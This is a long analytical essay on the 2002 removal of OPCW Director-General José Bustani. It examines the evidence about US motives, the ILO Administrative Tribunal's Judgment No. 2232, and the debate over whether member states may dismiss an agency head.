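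The best testimony comes from Avis Bohlen, a career diplomat and former top deputy to Bolton. She told the Associated Press that Bolton did not originate the idea of removing Bustani but "leaped on it enthusiastically" and took charge. She said Bustani's initiative on Iraq was what "made Bolton decide he had to go". Bohlen and Ralph Earle, a veteran American arms negotiator, thought Bustani should have consulted Washington about Iraq, though they accepted that recruiting members was part of his job. Earle also thought that Bustani had mismanaged the OPCW and had "a big ego". Bohlen was speaking three years later about another person's reasons, but she had worked closely with Bolton, was no partisan of Bustani, and had nothing obvious to gain.

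Bolton has consistently denied that Iraq was the reason. In 2003 he told the Associated Press that Iraq was "completely irrelevant" to Bustani's responsibilities. In a New York Times report that the Star-Advertiser reprinted as *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* (2013), he insisted that Bustani was removed for incompetence. He said that Bustani had been offered a "gracious and dignified exit" and had begun to talk about Iraq only "after we invaded".

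The last claim is false. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that an unnamed State Department official dismissed Bustani's claim about Iraq as "silly" on 29 March 2002, a year before the invasion. Bustani also listed Iraq among the American complaints in his letter of 2 April. Bolton's mistake makes his denial less reliable, but it does not prove that Iraq was his motive.

In the same report, the former Brazilian foreign minister Celso Lafer recalled that Powell told him at a private meeting in early 2002 that people in the administration did not want Bustani to stay, and that his role was to pass this on. Lafer named Bolton and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, as the main people behind the demand. Powell also discussed Bustani by telephone with the British foreign secretary on 1 March, according to Hansard.

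Bustani's later account does not fully match what he said in 2002. In 2013 he said that Iraq and Libya had shown interest in joining the OPCW in late 2001, and that his inspectors were planning to visit Iraq in January 2002. The plans "caused an uproar in Washington", he said, and by the end of December he knew that the Americans wanted him out. Yet on 21 February 2002 he wrote to Powell that he had learned of the campaign "only in the last few days" and knew of nothing that could have caused it. The two versions cannot both be accurate, though he may have been feigning surprise in the letter to keep the conversation open. His letters and speeches of 2002 defend his efforts to recruit Iraq but do not mention a visit planned for January.

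The United States could also have objected to Bustani's role in Iraq without fearing that he would find nothing there. It may have wanted to keep the matter in the Security Council, where it had more control, or have worried that weaker OPCW inspections would replace the UN's. Bohlen's account supports the claim that Bolton acted because of Iraq, but it does not show that he acted to protect a plan for war.

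### Inspections in the United States

Bustani also believed that he had angered Washington by treating it like any other member. He told the Conference that inspectors should have the same access in every country and no state should choose what they could verify. He said that soon after his election in 1997, a member he did not name had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report.

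In his most serious allegation, Bustani wrote in a Brazilian journal in 2002 that Bolton had telephoned him in June 2001 and tried "in a menacing tone" to interfere in his decisions. He told Le Monde that Bolton wanted him to overlook some results of inspections in the United States and to hire particular Americans. Bustani said he had refused. If his account is true, the call was a clear breach of the duty not to influence the Director-General, months before the dispute over Iraq reached a crisis. Bustani is the only source for the call, and Bolton declined to comment when the Associated Press asked about the affair in 2005.

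There is more evidence of ordinary friction over inspections. The Secretariat and the United States had failed to agree on the rules for inspecting two American sites, at Anniston and Tooele, according to the CBW Conventions Bulletin. In *US Unilateralism*, the Labour MP Lynne Jones quoted Bustani as telling British members of Parliament after his dismissal that six industrial inspections in the United States remained open, partly because inspectors had been denied access. These may be the six unresolved cases he had reported to the Council in March. Hansard records that the British government told Parliament it had no reason to doubt American compliance.

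The Americans accused Bustani of misusing inspections. In March 2001, weeks after the major contributors had protested about his cuts, he decided to carry out all 25 industrial inspections planned for the year in the two months before the Conference met in May. Those governments could easily have seen this as retaliation. Bustani replied that he only wanted to get more of the programme done, and that Gee and the director of verification had agreed. He added that he could not pick the sites, and that the only change to the plan reduced the number of inspections in the United States. That reduction is hard to reconcile with an attempt to punish Washington, though the charge concerned five states.

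### The renewal of 2000 and the timing

The United States helped give Bustani a second term, which is strange if he had been failing for years. He told Powell that his early renewal in May 2000 had come "at the specific initiative of the US". According to Mills, Mahley also told the American staff that the United States had been responsible for the renewal, and said it now had to correct a "grievous error" by the previous administration.

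Bustani and his main accuser gave the same account, so it is probably right. It weakens the OPCW's later claim that doubtful members had accepted him because there was no other candidate. Those members had time to look for one, since his first term still had a year to run. The lack of a rival may even have resulted from American support, because few governments would have put up a candidate against an incumbent whom Washington wanted to keep.

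American praise in 2001 is weaker evidence in his favour. Mahley said that Powell's letter of February 2001 had carefully praised the organisation and not its head. But Bustani wrote to Powell that the letter also supported his own efforts to bring in "countries of proliferation concern", and Bustani had little reason to misdescribe the letter to the man who had signed it. If he was right, Powell had endorsed the general aim of recruiting countries like Iraq a year before the State Department objected to it. Still, governments often thank officials they criticise in private. The American delegate praised Bustani's "tireless work" in May 2001, a month after British representatives had pressed him to improve his financial controls.

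Since the renewal, the OPCW's finances had deteriorated, which fits the mismanagement explanation, and the Bush administration had taken office in January 2001, which fits the Iraq explanation. The quarrels over money in early 2001 came before the late-2001 plans for Iraq, so Iraq cannot account for all of the dissatisfaction with Bustani.

Money explains the urgency less well than Iraq does. In 2001 the major contributors had asked for better controls and a smaller budget, but by February 2002 the United States wanted Bustani gone within 30 days. In the meantime, Iraq had become far more important to Washington. The attempt to remove Gee could also explain the timing, but Brugger gave no date for it.

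Bohlen's account fits these facts best. American officials were already unhappy with Bustani, partly for good reasons, and his initiative on Iraq persuaded Bolton to get rid of him. How far Powell, Rumsfeld or the White House shared Bolton's reasons is unknown. The 47 other governments that voted for removal had reasons of their own. India, for example, spoke strongly for Bustani in March and abstained, according to Jones. In April it voted against him. Bustani told Saxena, of the Indian newspaper The Hindu, that Washington had pressured India, but he offered no proof.

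### Could Iraqi membership have prevented the war?

Bustani told Saxena in 2013 that there would have been no war if his plan for inspections in Iraq had gone ahead. Avoiding war that way would have required Iraq to join the Convention and cooperate, the inspectors to show convincingly that it had no chemical weapons, and American policy to change as a result, none of which was certain.

Even a clean report would have left room for doubt. Routine inspections cover the sites that a member declares, so the United States could have said that Iraq was hiding weapons elsewhere. If Iraq had joined the convention, the United States could have tested that claim by requesting a challenge inspection anywhere in the country, and its accusations would have looked weaker if it had declined to. But the accusations also covered biological and nuclear weapons, which the OPCW does not inspect.

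Later events count against Bustani's claim. UN inspectors led by Hans Blix returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States still invaded in March 2003. Blix told the Arms Control Association after the invasion that the American military would not have expected to "stumble on weapons" if it had studied the UN inspectors' reports. He thought Washington had given the UN little attention, and Washington might have treated the OPCW the same way.

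Bustani's inspectors could have reported earlier, however, before Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002 and before most of the invasion force reached the region. A report at that stage might have lost the United States some support at home and among its allies. It is impossible to know whether that loss would have been enough to stop the invasion.

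## What did the ILO tribunal decide, and what changed afterwards?

On 19 July 2002, three days after the Executive Council had recommended Pfirter as his successor, Bustani filed a complaint against his dismissal with the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva. The Tribunal ruled in his favour on 16 July 2003. By then Pfirter had held the post for almost a year, and Bustani had not asked to be reinstated.

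### Why the OPCW answered to a court in Geneva

International organisations are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, so their employees need somewhere else to sue them. The ILO's Tribunal dates from 1927. Petrović (2017), in *90 years of contribution of the Administrative Tribunal*, reports that by 2017 it covered about sixty organisations besides the ILO, with more than 60,000 officials, and that its seven judges came from the highest national courts.

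An organisation accepts the Tribunal's jurisdiction by sending the ILO a declaration, which the ILO's governing body must approve. Bustani sent the OPCW's declaration in a letter of 2 July 1997, seven weeks after his appointment as Director-General. The OPCW's staff regulations gave "staff members" a right to appeal to the Tribunal against administrative decisions that broke the terms of their appointment. Neither the declaration nor the regulations mentioned complaints by the head of the organisation, and the OPCW based much of its defence on that omission.

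Judges Michel Gentot, James Hugessen and Mary Gaudron decided the case from written submissions alone because neither side asked for a hearing. They therefore questioned no witnesses about Iraq, the budget or the threats to withhold money.

### The OPCW's objections

Nine of the judgment's eighteen numbered paragraphs deal with whether the Administrative Tribunal could hear the complaint, and only two contain the reasoning on whether the dismissal was lawful.

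The OPCW argued that the staff's right of appeal did not extend to the Director-General because he was not a staff member. Its regulations place the staff under the Director-General's authority, and its staff rules apply to people the Director-General has appointed. The OPCW reasoned that he could not be his own subordinate or appointee. Bustani replied that the OPCW's agreement with the Netherlands, its host country, counted the Director-General among its "officials", and that his contract gave him the benefits set out in the staff regulations.

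The judges had no doubt that Bustani was an "official", the term used in the Tribunal's statute, and called him the "foremost" official of the OPCW. Whether he was also a "staff member" was harder to decide. The judges pointed out that the Conference had set his pay and given him benefits under the same regulations as other senior staff. They also classed him as an international civil servant, and therefore a staff member, because the ban on government instructions in paragraph 46 applies to both him and the staff. This second argument could apply well beyond the OPCW, because other organisations impose a similar ban on their heads.

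The OPCW then argued that a court can judge disputes with an agency head only by express agreement. It cited UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which had realised that neither its rules nor its Director-General's contract named a court for such disputes. In 1999 UNESCO added a clause to the contract giving the Tribunal jurisdiction, which the OPCW had not done. The OPCW also quoted an earlier judgment in which the Tribunal had held that it could hear a case otherwise outside its jurisdiction only if the parties expressly agreed.

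The judges accepted that UNESCO's clause had cleared up a possible difficulty, but not that an organisation without such a clause had barred its head from the Tribunal. They saw no need for a special agreement, because the OPCW had already accepted the Tribunal's jurisdiction over disputes with "its employees" and they had found that Bustani was one. This reasoning is consistent, but it depends entirely on that finding, so it will not persuade a lawyer who thinks that a Director-General is a different kind of officer from an inspector or an accountant.

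Staff could appeal only against administrative decisions, and the OPCW next objected that the vote of 22 April was a political decision by its highest political body. The Tribunal had set a loose precedent when it refused to review a resolution of the Plenipotentiary Conference of the International Telecommunication Union, which acts as that organisation's legislature. Bustani argued that the OPCW's Conference had acted as his employer both when it appointed him and when it dismissed him.

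The Tribunal agreed with Bustani in substance. The judges wrote that ending an international civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision, "even if it is based on political considerations". The decision was open to review even though the Conference was the organisation's highest body, because any individual decision that may breach someone's contract can be reviewed. The judges briefly dismissed the telecommunication case as plainly different, presumably because it concerned a legislative body's resolution rather than one person's job.

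This was probably the most important step in the judgment. Under the OPCW's argument, the members could have avoided review of a dismissal by having the Conference make the decision instead of a lower body. But an agency head has a political role as well as a contract, as the legal commentary *Casenote* stresses, and the judges dealt only with the contract.

The last objection was that Bustani had skipped a step before going to the Tribunal. Staff normally had to go to an internal Appeals Council first, but both sides admitted that this made no sense for him. He would have had to appeal a Conference decision to a panel set up under his own former authority, and his successor would have made the final ruling. The OPCW suggested that he could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration, and noted that he had tried none of them.

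The judges held that unsuitable rules could not deprive an international civil servant of access to a judge. They added that the staff rules did permit a direct appeal. But the rule they cited allows this "in agreement with the Director-General", and they did not explain whose agreement Bustani should have obtained after the Conference had removed him. Their main reason, which was stronger, was that only the Conference could have reversed its own decision, and nobody expected it to do so.

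### Why the dismissal was unlawful

On the dismissal itself, Bustani argued that the United States had not followed the rules for calling the special session, and that the Conference had no power to dismiss him, at least without a recommendation from the Executive Council. He said the Convention let the Conference appoint a Director-General or renew a Director-General's term, but deliberately left out dismissal, except perhaps for something close to a crime. He also complained that the Conference gave no proper reasons for its decision, and that the decision breached his contract and resulted from American threats to withhold money.

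The OPCW answered that a loss of confidence was an exceptional circumstance that endangered the organisation, and so a legitimate reason to end the contract. It denied that the Conference had acted as a court of appeal from the Council's vote in March, since the Council had considered only whether to invite Bustani to resign. Bustani replied that if the Council had only discussed an invitation, it had never recommended his dismissal.

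The Tribunal agreed with the OPCW that the members had convened the session correctly. It also found that the Conference had a "broad competence" over matters within the scope of the Convention.

The judges then examined the Conference's decision, which mentioned only a "lack of confidence" that put the organisation in jeopardy. They called the stated reasons "extremely vague" and described the motion as a genuine vote of no confidence, although they acknowledged that Bustani knew the American complaints and had replied to them. They were also willing to assume that most of the governments in favour had meant to endorse the complaints.

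The judges gave little weight to the OPCW's claim that some members already had reservations about Bustani when they renewed his appointment, since the vote had been unanimous. The members also let the renewal go ahead after complaining to him. An exchange of letters formalised it on 23 February 2001, the day the major contributors jointly protested.

The judges rejected the idea that the body that appoints the head of an international organisation can dismiss that person as a national parliament dismisses a government, by a vote of no confidence and without proof of wrongdoing. Mahley's comparison of the Conference with a company's shareholders had rested on a similar idea. The judges wrote that independence protects the organisation as well as the official, and that a fixed term of office helps protect a head's independence. If the appointing body could end the term in its "unfettered discretion",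 officials would be exposed "to pressures and to political change". The judges found that this would violate the principles on which international organisations work, and they cited paragraphs 46 and 47 of Article VIII as statements of those principles.

The judges could not rule out that "grave misconduct" might, as an exception, justify such a dismissal. Because the dismissal would then be a punishment, the official would first have to be able to defend himself effectively "before an independent and impartial body". Bustani had "no procedural guarantee" of this sort. The judges therefore found that his dismissal breached his contract and the general principles of law that govern the international civil service.

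Bustani had been able to answer the charges in writing and at the special session, which may make the last finding seem harsh on the OPCW. But he was answering to the governments that were about to vote, and 25 of them had already put their names to the motion. The inquiry he had offered to undergo, which the United States had declined, might have provided the independent body that the judges found missing.

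The dismissal might have been unlawful even after a fair inquiry. The best-supported charge against Bustani, the overspending of 2000, looks more like poor management than grave misconduct. The judges did not have to decide whether serious incompetence, proved before an independent panel, could also justify removing a Director-General.

### What the judges did not decide

The tribunal did not rule on Bustani's argument that the Conference had misused its authority under American pressure. The judges had already found the dismissal unlawful for other reasons, so they declined to examine his remaining arguments. No court has therefore established whether the United States threatened to withhold its contribution, or whether such a threat would breach a member's duty under paragraph 47 not to influence the Director-General. The judgment does not prove that the United States removed Bustani illegally,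 although his supporters sometimes treat it as proof.

The judges wrote that the Conference "felt bound" to end his appointment "at the insistent request of the United States". Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, treats the second phrase as a finding by the Tribunal. That reading is fair, but the finding is limited. Any member may request a special session and argue for a motion, even insistently, and the ruling does not depend on why the other members agreed. The Conference would still have lost the case if it had used the same procedure to remove Bustani entirely of its own accord.

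The ruling gives agency heads less protection if a powerful member presses the others into bringing specific charges of misconduct before an independent panel, and the panel upholds them. The members would then have met the Tribunal's conditions, and a dismissed head would have to rely on the argument about misuse of authority, which the judges did not rule on.

They also made no finding on whether Bustani had run the OPCW well, so the judgment cannot settle whether the American charges were true.

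### What the ruling cost, and who bore the cost

The judges set aside the Conference's decision. They ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani what he would have earned between his dismissal and the end of his term on 12 May 2005, excluding his allowance for official entertaining. They deducted any money the OPCW had paid him when he left, but not anything he might earn elsewhere during that period. They also awarded him €50,000 in moral damages, which compensate for suffering and injury to reputation, and €5,000 for legal costs.

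Bustani had asked for €1 million in moral damages and received €50,000. He had said he would give the million to the OPCW's technical assistance programme for developing countries, but the judges left him free to use the award as he liked.

The judgment does not state the amount of lost pay, but the terms that the Conference set for Bustani's successor, Pfirter, allow a rough estimate. Pfirter's net base salary was $142,813 a year with dependants or $127,000 without. At those rates, three years and three weeks of pay would be about $390,000 to $440,000. Cost-of-living supplements and other benefits would raise the total, and the deduction for payments on leaving would lower it, perhaps by a lot. If most of the €217,335 that three ambassadors had estimated before the vote was severance pay, the OPCW had already paid Bustani a good part of what the judges later awarded.

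This was a modest sum for the OPCW. Even twice the higher estimate would have been less than 2 per cent of its 2002 budget.

The OPCW had to pay the whole award, because the Tribunal hears complaints against organisations that have accepted its jurisdiction and cannot order a member state to pay. The members in effect shared the cost through their assessed contributions. The American share of the €55,000 in moral damages and costs would have been about €12,000. Brazil and the six other states that had voted against the dismissal also had to contribute, as did the 43 that had abstained.

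The compensation would do little to deter a government from forcing out an agency head. The United States had reportedly been ready to withhold about €6 million to get rid of Bustani. Its share of the compensation was tiny by comparison, and it had secured his removal fifteen months before the ruling.

### Did the OPCW pay?

The OPCW did not pay promptly. The chairman of the Conference sent the judgment to the members on 24 July 2003. In a September cable, American diplomats in The Hague listed the judgment among the topics for the coming session of the Executive Council, as the one that would be "difficult to avoid discussing". A New Zealand news site later published the cable (Scoop's *Cablegate*). On 20 October, the day the Conference opened its annual session, Bustani asked the Tribunal to enforce the judgment.

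The Conference took up the matter on the last day of the session. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2003), it "noted" the judgment, a term that implies neither agreement nor protest. It told the OPCW's lawyers to seek a full and final settlement with Bustani's lawyers. The OPCW reserved the right to ask the Tribunal to review the damages if the talks failed.

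Another American cable, published by Scoop as *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, describes the discussion. The Brazilian delegate refused to associate himself with the plan and said that international law required immediate payment. Canada doubted that the Tribunal had jurisdiction but did not want to block a plan that most members supported. The American ambassador, Eric Javits, denied that the OPCW was breaking the law. He argued that paying before trying to reduce the damages would be "premature and imprudent", and he criticised Bustani for going back to the Tribunal before the Conference had met on the subject. He also said he understood the plan to commit the OPCW to returning to the Tribunal if the talks failed, and nobody objected.

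The cable gives the American view of the American side's own performance, but the OPCW's report confirms the decision and records that Brazil, Canada and the United States made statements. The United States, which had demanded Bustani's dismissal, was now trying to reduce his compensation for it.

The Conference reserved the right to challenge only the amount awarded. It did not ask for a review of the finding that the dismissal was unlawful, and Canada's doubts about jurisdiction led to no formal challenge. To that extent the members accepted the ruling, although they did not say so. They also did not ask for a procedure for removing a Director-General to be drafted, which would have been an obvious response, since the tribunal had faulted them for having none.

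It remains unclear whether the talks produced a settlement, and how much money Bustani finally received.

### How much influence has the judgment had?

The ruling binds the OPCW in Bustani's case. For anyone else it is a precedent, and its value depends on whether judges follow it.

Other international administrative tribunals have seldom had reason to cite Judgment No. 2232. Morgan-Foster (2026), in *Towards a universal law governing the international civil service*, lists the decisions in which they have cited the ILO Tribunal's judgments. No. 2232 appears once, in a decision of the Commonwealth Secretariat's tribunal that also cites at least ten other ILO judgments. Some older ILO judgments appear more than twenty times.

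Judges have had few chances to apply the ruling to another agency head, so the low count does not mean that they have rejected it. Most disputes in these tribunals concern pay, promotion, contracts or discipline, and very few agency heads lose their posts in the middle of a term and then sue. The list also leaves out the ILO Tribunal's own later judgments, which would matter most to a future Director-General of the OPCW because he or she would have to bring a claim there. The ruling has had little visible influence on other courts, and nobody can be sure how judges would treat it in a second case of the same kind.

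The OPCW is still subject to the Tribunal's rulings. When the Conference met in October 2003, former inspectors were suing over contracts that the OPCW had not renewed. Staff representatives wanted the members to suspend a new limit on length of service until the Tribunal had ruled. Pfirter replied that only the Conference could suspend a policy it had adopted, and no member proposed doing so, according to the cable published by Scoop.

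The Tribunal ruled against the OPCW again in late 2025, over its censure of a former inspector named Whelan, who disputed the organisation's findings on an alleged chemical attack at Douma in Syria. Al-Bab (2026) reports that the judges found the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000, far less than the €350,000 he had first sought. Some of his supporters presented the ruling as proof that he was right about Douma, although the judges had considered only how the OPCW disciplined him. People have read too much into the Bustani judgment in a similar way.

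### The Director-General's contract since 2002

On 25 July 2002, six days after Bustani filed his complaint, the members appointed Pfirter and adopted new terms for the job. This gave them an early opportunity to settle in writing how a Director-General could lose the post.

The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) deal mostly with money. Besides the salary, they grant €25,000 a year for official entertaining and up to €102,000 for the rent and running costs of a suitable residence, towards which the Director-General contributes up to €24,000. The Director-General can resign by giving the Executive Council six months' written notice. The members had just removed Bustani with immediate effect, but the terms list no grounds for dismissal, provide for no hearing and require no notice from the members.

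The terms also name no court for disputes. Four months later, in its reply to Bustani's complaint, the OPCW cited UNESCO's clause as the proper way to give the Tribunal jurisdiction over an agency head, although the contract it had just written had no such clause. The published decision does not give a reason for the omission. The OPCW's lawyers may have preferred to leave the clause out while they were arguing that its absence excluded the Tribunal, or the members may have simply copied the old terms and updated the pay.

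After July 2003, leaving the contract unchanged gave future heads more protection than Bustani had when he signed his, at least if the Tribunal follows its own ruling. The judges had held that a Director-General could sue without a special clause, and that the Conference could not dismiss one at will just because the contract did not forbid it. The members may have realised this and been content with it. They may equally have wanted to avoid reopening a quarrel that had split them, since to agree any text on removal they would have had to decide whether the 2002 vote had been right.

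The OPCW's member states have kept the 2002 contract terms ever since. In November 2021 the OPCW's Conference renewed the appointment of the Spanish diplomat Fernando Arias and authorised its chairperson to conclude his contract on those terms. The Conference's *Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025) uses nearly the same words for Sabrina Dallafior Matter, whose term began on 25 July 2026 and runs until 24 July 2030.

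The members do revise the Director-General's terms on pay. The 2002 decision lets the Executive Council adjust the terms, after consulting the Director-General, to keep them in line with those of other agency heads or of the OPCW's own staff. In March 2026 the Council used this power to set the gross salary at $298,001, according to the OPCW's *Adjustment to the Director-General's Gross Salary* (2026). It also decided that future changes in the salary of the head of the United Nations Development Programme would apply provisionally to the Director-General until the Council confirmed them. This makes it a little harder for members to put pressure on a Director-General by holding up a routine pay rise.

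The Council has never had a comparable standard for dismissal. Neither the Convention nor the published terms of Dallafior Matter's appointment include a procedure for removing her. Members who wanted to remove her could still try to use the Conference's general powers, as the United States did in 2002, and two-thirds of those present and voting would again be enough. She would then have a strong case for compensation at the Tribunal, but she would probably wait a year or more for a judgment, with someone else already in her post.

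## May member states dismiss the head they appointed?

The Convention does not mention dismissal, so the answer depends on how one interprets the omission. In 2002 the United States thought the members could dismiss a Director-General whenever they wished, while the OPCW's own Legal Adviser thought they could not do so at all before the term ended. The Tribunal took a position between the two, and legal scholars have since questioned its reasoning.

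### Serving at the members' pleasure

The day after the vote, Mahley told the Conference that the Director-General serves at the members' "pleasure", meaning they can end the appointment at any time without giving a reason. He compared the Director-General to a company's chief executive, who carries out the policies of the shareholders and the board.

Mahley said that the Director-General was "not a mere functionary", should have reasonable managerial freedom and should actively promote universal membership of the Convention. Bustani could have cited that last point in defence of his approach to Iraq. But a head who serves at the members' pleasure has this freedom only as long as they like how he uses it. Mahley also advised consulting "key delegations" informally on important issues. That is sensible advice, but a head who consults a delegation will find it hard to refuse what it wants if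 it can organise his dismissal.

The comparison with a company fails on the most important point, which is whether those who appoint the head want the job done well. Shareholders generally want their chief executive to succeed, and the chief executive does not inspect their factories and report violations. A state under inspection may prefer inspectors who do their job badly. The comparison also does not fully support Mahley's case. A company can usually dismiss its chief executive before a fixed contract ends, but it then owes compensation. By the same reasoning, the Conference could have had the power to remove Bustani and still have broken his contract by using it.

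A more general argument is that the power to appoint implies the power to dismiss. Many national legal systems presume this, because otherwise a body might have to keep an official whom nobody could remove. The presumption does not hold where the law indicates otherwise, as a fixed term of office may. Applied strictly, the argument would even have counted against the American motion, because the Conference can appoint a Director-General only on the Council's recommendation. If dismissal follows the same procedure, it also needs a recommendation, and the Council had just rejected a motion asking Bustani to step down. Bustani made a version of this procedural argument, but the Tribunal decided the case without ruling on it.

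The OPCW made a narrower claim than Mahley when it defended the dismissal before the Administrative Tribunal. It argued that a loss of confidence was an exceptional circumstance, which implies that the members do need a reason. Bustani replied that neither the Convention nor the rules of procedure provided for a motion of no confidence, and that such a serious accusation had to refer to specific acts. His reply is convincing, because any majority large enough to dismiss a head can also declare that it has lost confidence in him, so the OPCW's limit would hardly restrain anyone.

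In his speech of 21 April, Mahley complained that Bustani did not consider himself accountable to the member states "either as a group or individually". If Bustani did reject accountability to the group, it was fair to criticise him for that, but not for rejecting accountability to individual states, because under paragraph 46 the Director-General does not answer to them. Brazil's delegate, Luiz Augusto de Araujo, drew this distinction the same day, saying that Bustani answered to the membership "as a whole". The Acronym Institute published both statements.

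The vote of 22 April is weak evidence that member states may dismiss a head at will. The later practice of a treaty's members can help to show what the treaty means, but only if it reflects their agreement. Only about a third of the members voted for the dismissal, and the United States denied that it set a precedent. The episode is better described as the practice of the United States than as the practice of the OPCW's members, and Sean Murphy's note on it, *U.S. Initiative to Oust OPCW Director-General*, appeared in a section of the American Journal of International Law on United States practice.

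### No removal before the end of the term

The Legal Adviser gave Bustani an opinion on 15 March 2002, four days before the Council met. The opinion starts from the four-year term in paragraph 43, then cites the ban on government instructions, each state's duty not to influence the Director-General, and the immunities he needs to work independently. The Legal Adviser concluded that the members could not, at any point in the Director-General's term, take action against him that would jeopardise his independence. They could have declined to renew Bustani's appointment in 2000, but they renewed it.

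There is a good argument that member states may not dismiss the head at will. A four-year term gives a head little security if the members can end it whenever they like, and Bustani's letter of appointment gave him a right to resign without giving the organisation a matching right to dismiss him.

But the provisions the Legal Adviser relies on do not fully support the conclusion. The duty not to influence the Director-General binds each member state, and immunities mainly protect officials from national authorities. Neither clearly restricts a collective decision of the Conference. The Legal Adviser also mentions that the Director-General is responsible to the Conference and the Council, but does not explain what this responsibility means if they can do nothing about a bad head until the term ends.

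Organisations usually understand independence more narrowly than the Legal Adviser did. Drawing on experience as a lawyer at the United Nations and NATO, Tavadian (2024) writes in *The international civil service* that independence typically protects officials from individual member states, while the secretariat remains under the authority of a governing body of several members. On this understanding, a Conference vote does not violate a head's independence just because it ends his career.

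The 2002 vote was a collective decision by the Conference, but it followed a campaign by the United States, which was reportedly ready to withhold its contributions. The Legal Adviser's rule would have stopped the United States, but only by preventing all the member states from ever dismissing a Director-General.

The members also probably didn't leave dismissal out of the contract on purpose. In December 1997, seven months after appointing Bustani, the Conference acknowledged that it had received no recommendation on his terms. According to the OPCW's record of the decision, some members thought the existing arrangements contained "substantial anomalies". The Conference ordered a survey of the contracts of other agency heads and listed what Bustani's should cover: salary, allowances, benefits and housing. This suggests that the governments were worried about overpaying their first Director-General,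 not that they had decided he should be irremovable. It doesn't show what the Convention's drafters had intended several years earlier.

An absolute bar on removal would protect even a head who had given up his independence. Tavadian describes how the independence of the League of Nations' secretariat eroded under its second Secretary-General, Joseph Avenol. If a Director-General began taking orders from a government, the Legal Adviser's reading would leave the other members with no remedy until the term ended. The opinion makes no exception for crime or incapacity either.

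On 21 April 2002, Bustani circulated his Legal Adviser's opinion that the member states had no right to dismiss him, but he did not fully accept it himself. In his speech that day, published by the OPCW, he said that no head should lose office without due process, evidence of wrongdoing and an independent investigation, which implies that the members could dismiss a head if they met those conditions. He also spoke of giving all of them, and not only the most powerful, "the right to oust me".

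### Removal only for misconduct

Under the Tribunal's position, the members may dismiss a head only for grave misconduct and after a fair hearing. This avoids the worst results of the other two positions. The members could remove a Director-General for corruption or for secretly working for a government, but not because a powerful state disliked their findings.

The judges drew this rule from general principles of law, which courts apply even where no treaty or regulation sets them out, and not from the Convention. Thévenot-Werner (2026) argues in *Report on General Principles as applied by International Administrative Tribunals* that such tribunals have at least an implicit power to identify these principles, and that the principles bind international organisations. If that is right, they limited what the Conference could do even though the Convention did not contain the rule.

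A head's independence requires that someone other than the accusers judge the charges, but it does not obviously rule out dismissal for incompetence as well as misconduct.

The OPCW's rules for its ordinary staff allow dismissal on broader grounds. The *Staff Regulations* (OPCW, 2017) let the Director-General dismiss employees whose work is unsatisfactory, whose integrity falls short or whose health prevents them from working. A special advisory board must first report on the case, and the employee can appeal. If misconduct is the only ground for removing a head, the Director-General has a protection against dismissal for poor work that an inspector lacks, which is odd given that the judgment classed the Director-General as a member of staff. However, the judges could not simply have applied the same regulation to him, because under it the Director-General appoints the board and decides the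 case.

The judges may not have meant to rule out every other ground, since nobody had asked them about a sick or incompetent head. The three positions give these results:

| Situation | Serving at pleasure | No removal during the term | The Tribunal's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head takes orders from a government | Removable | Not removable | Removable after a fair hearing |
| The head is too ill to work | Removable | Not removable | Not settled |
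| The head manages the agency very badly | Removable | Not removable | Doubtful |
| A major funder dislikes a competent head | Removable | Not removable | Not removable |

### Employee and office-holder

The question is difficult partly because a Director-General is both an employee and part of the structure that the treaty creates. The *Casenote* in the International Organizations Law Review calls the second role "constitutional".

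The OPCW was inconsistent about whether to treat Bustani as an employee. According to its report of the session, the three ambassadors who estimated the cost of the dismissal consulted the staff regulations and rules. Seven months later, the organisation told the Tribunal that these did not apply to him. The terms the OPCW gave his successor in July 2002 also included the separation allowances of senior staff.

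If the head is an employee, a dispute over dismissal is about a contract. The organisation may have to pay for ending the contract early, and the head can accept a settlement or resign. The other members have no particular stake in what the two sides agree.

If the head has a constitutional role in the organisation, protecting his office also protects the members that rely on honest inspection reports, including those that lost the vote. Compensating a dismissed head does not make up for those members' loss. But the constitutional role can also support the American side. Senior public officials often answer to a political body, and courts are usually reluctant to overrule that body's judgement of them. The role therefore shows that the answer depends on the Conference's powers and not only on the head's contract, but it does not by itself show that a head should have secure tenure.

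According to the *Casenote*, the judges treated Bustani as simply an employee as far as they could. The international lawyer Jan Klabbers makes the related criticism that the Tribunal took a shortcut. It subjected a highly political decision to the rule of law by removing the politics from it, without admitting that it was doing so. Klabbers calls this "constitutionalism in disguise". Constitutionalism here means that even an organisation's highest political body has to obey legal limits, much as a constitution limits a parliament. He objects less to these limits than to the Tribunal's lack of openness about imposing them.

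He is right about how the Tribunal came to hear the case, since it had jurisdiction only over disputes with employees. His criticism fits the rest of the judgment less well. The judges relied heavily on Bustani's position as head of the organisation when they explained why the dismissal was unlawful, referring specifically to the heads of organisations and to the organisations' proper functioning. They never explained why three judges of an employment court should set limits on the Conference, which a more open judgment would have had to do.

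Stanič, writing in the American Journal of International Law, gave more weight to the politics. She compared Bustani's dismissal with the case of Robert Watson, a climate scientist and critic of American policy who had lost his post on an international climate panel a few days earlier. The comparison concerns American pressure, the part of Bustani's complaint that the judges did not rule on.

### The ineffective head

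The hardest case for any rule that protects agency heads is a Director-General who has done nothing seriously wrong but is bad at the job. He might plan poorly, quarrel with the Council and drive away good inspectors. If the members can never remove him for a loss of confidence alone, they could have to keep him for up to four years. But if they can, the guarantee of independence protects only the heads who do not need it because no major funder dislikes them.

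One reply is that members can restrain a bad head by controlling the budget, the number of inspections and the approval of posts. These controls limit the damage a poor manager can do, but they are only a partial answer, because cutting a badly run agency's budget also hurts its inspectors.

A loss of confidence in the head is poor evidence of bad management, because a powerful state can cause it, as happened in 2002. An independent inquiry into the accounts or the treatment of staff is harder to influence. Member states that lose confidence in the head could therefore order such an inquiry, and consider dismissal if it finds serious failings. This would allow dismissal for more than grave misconduct, but it would still respect the Tribunal's concern that the accusers should not also be the judges.

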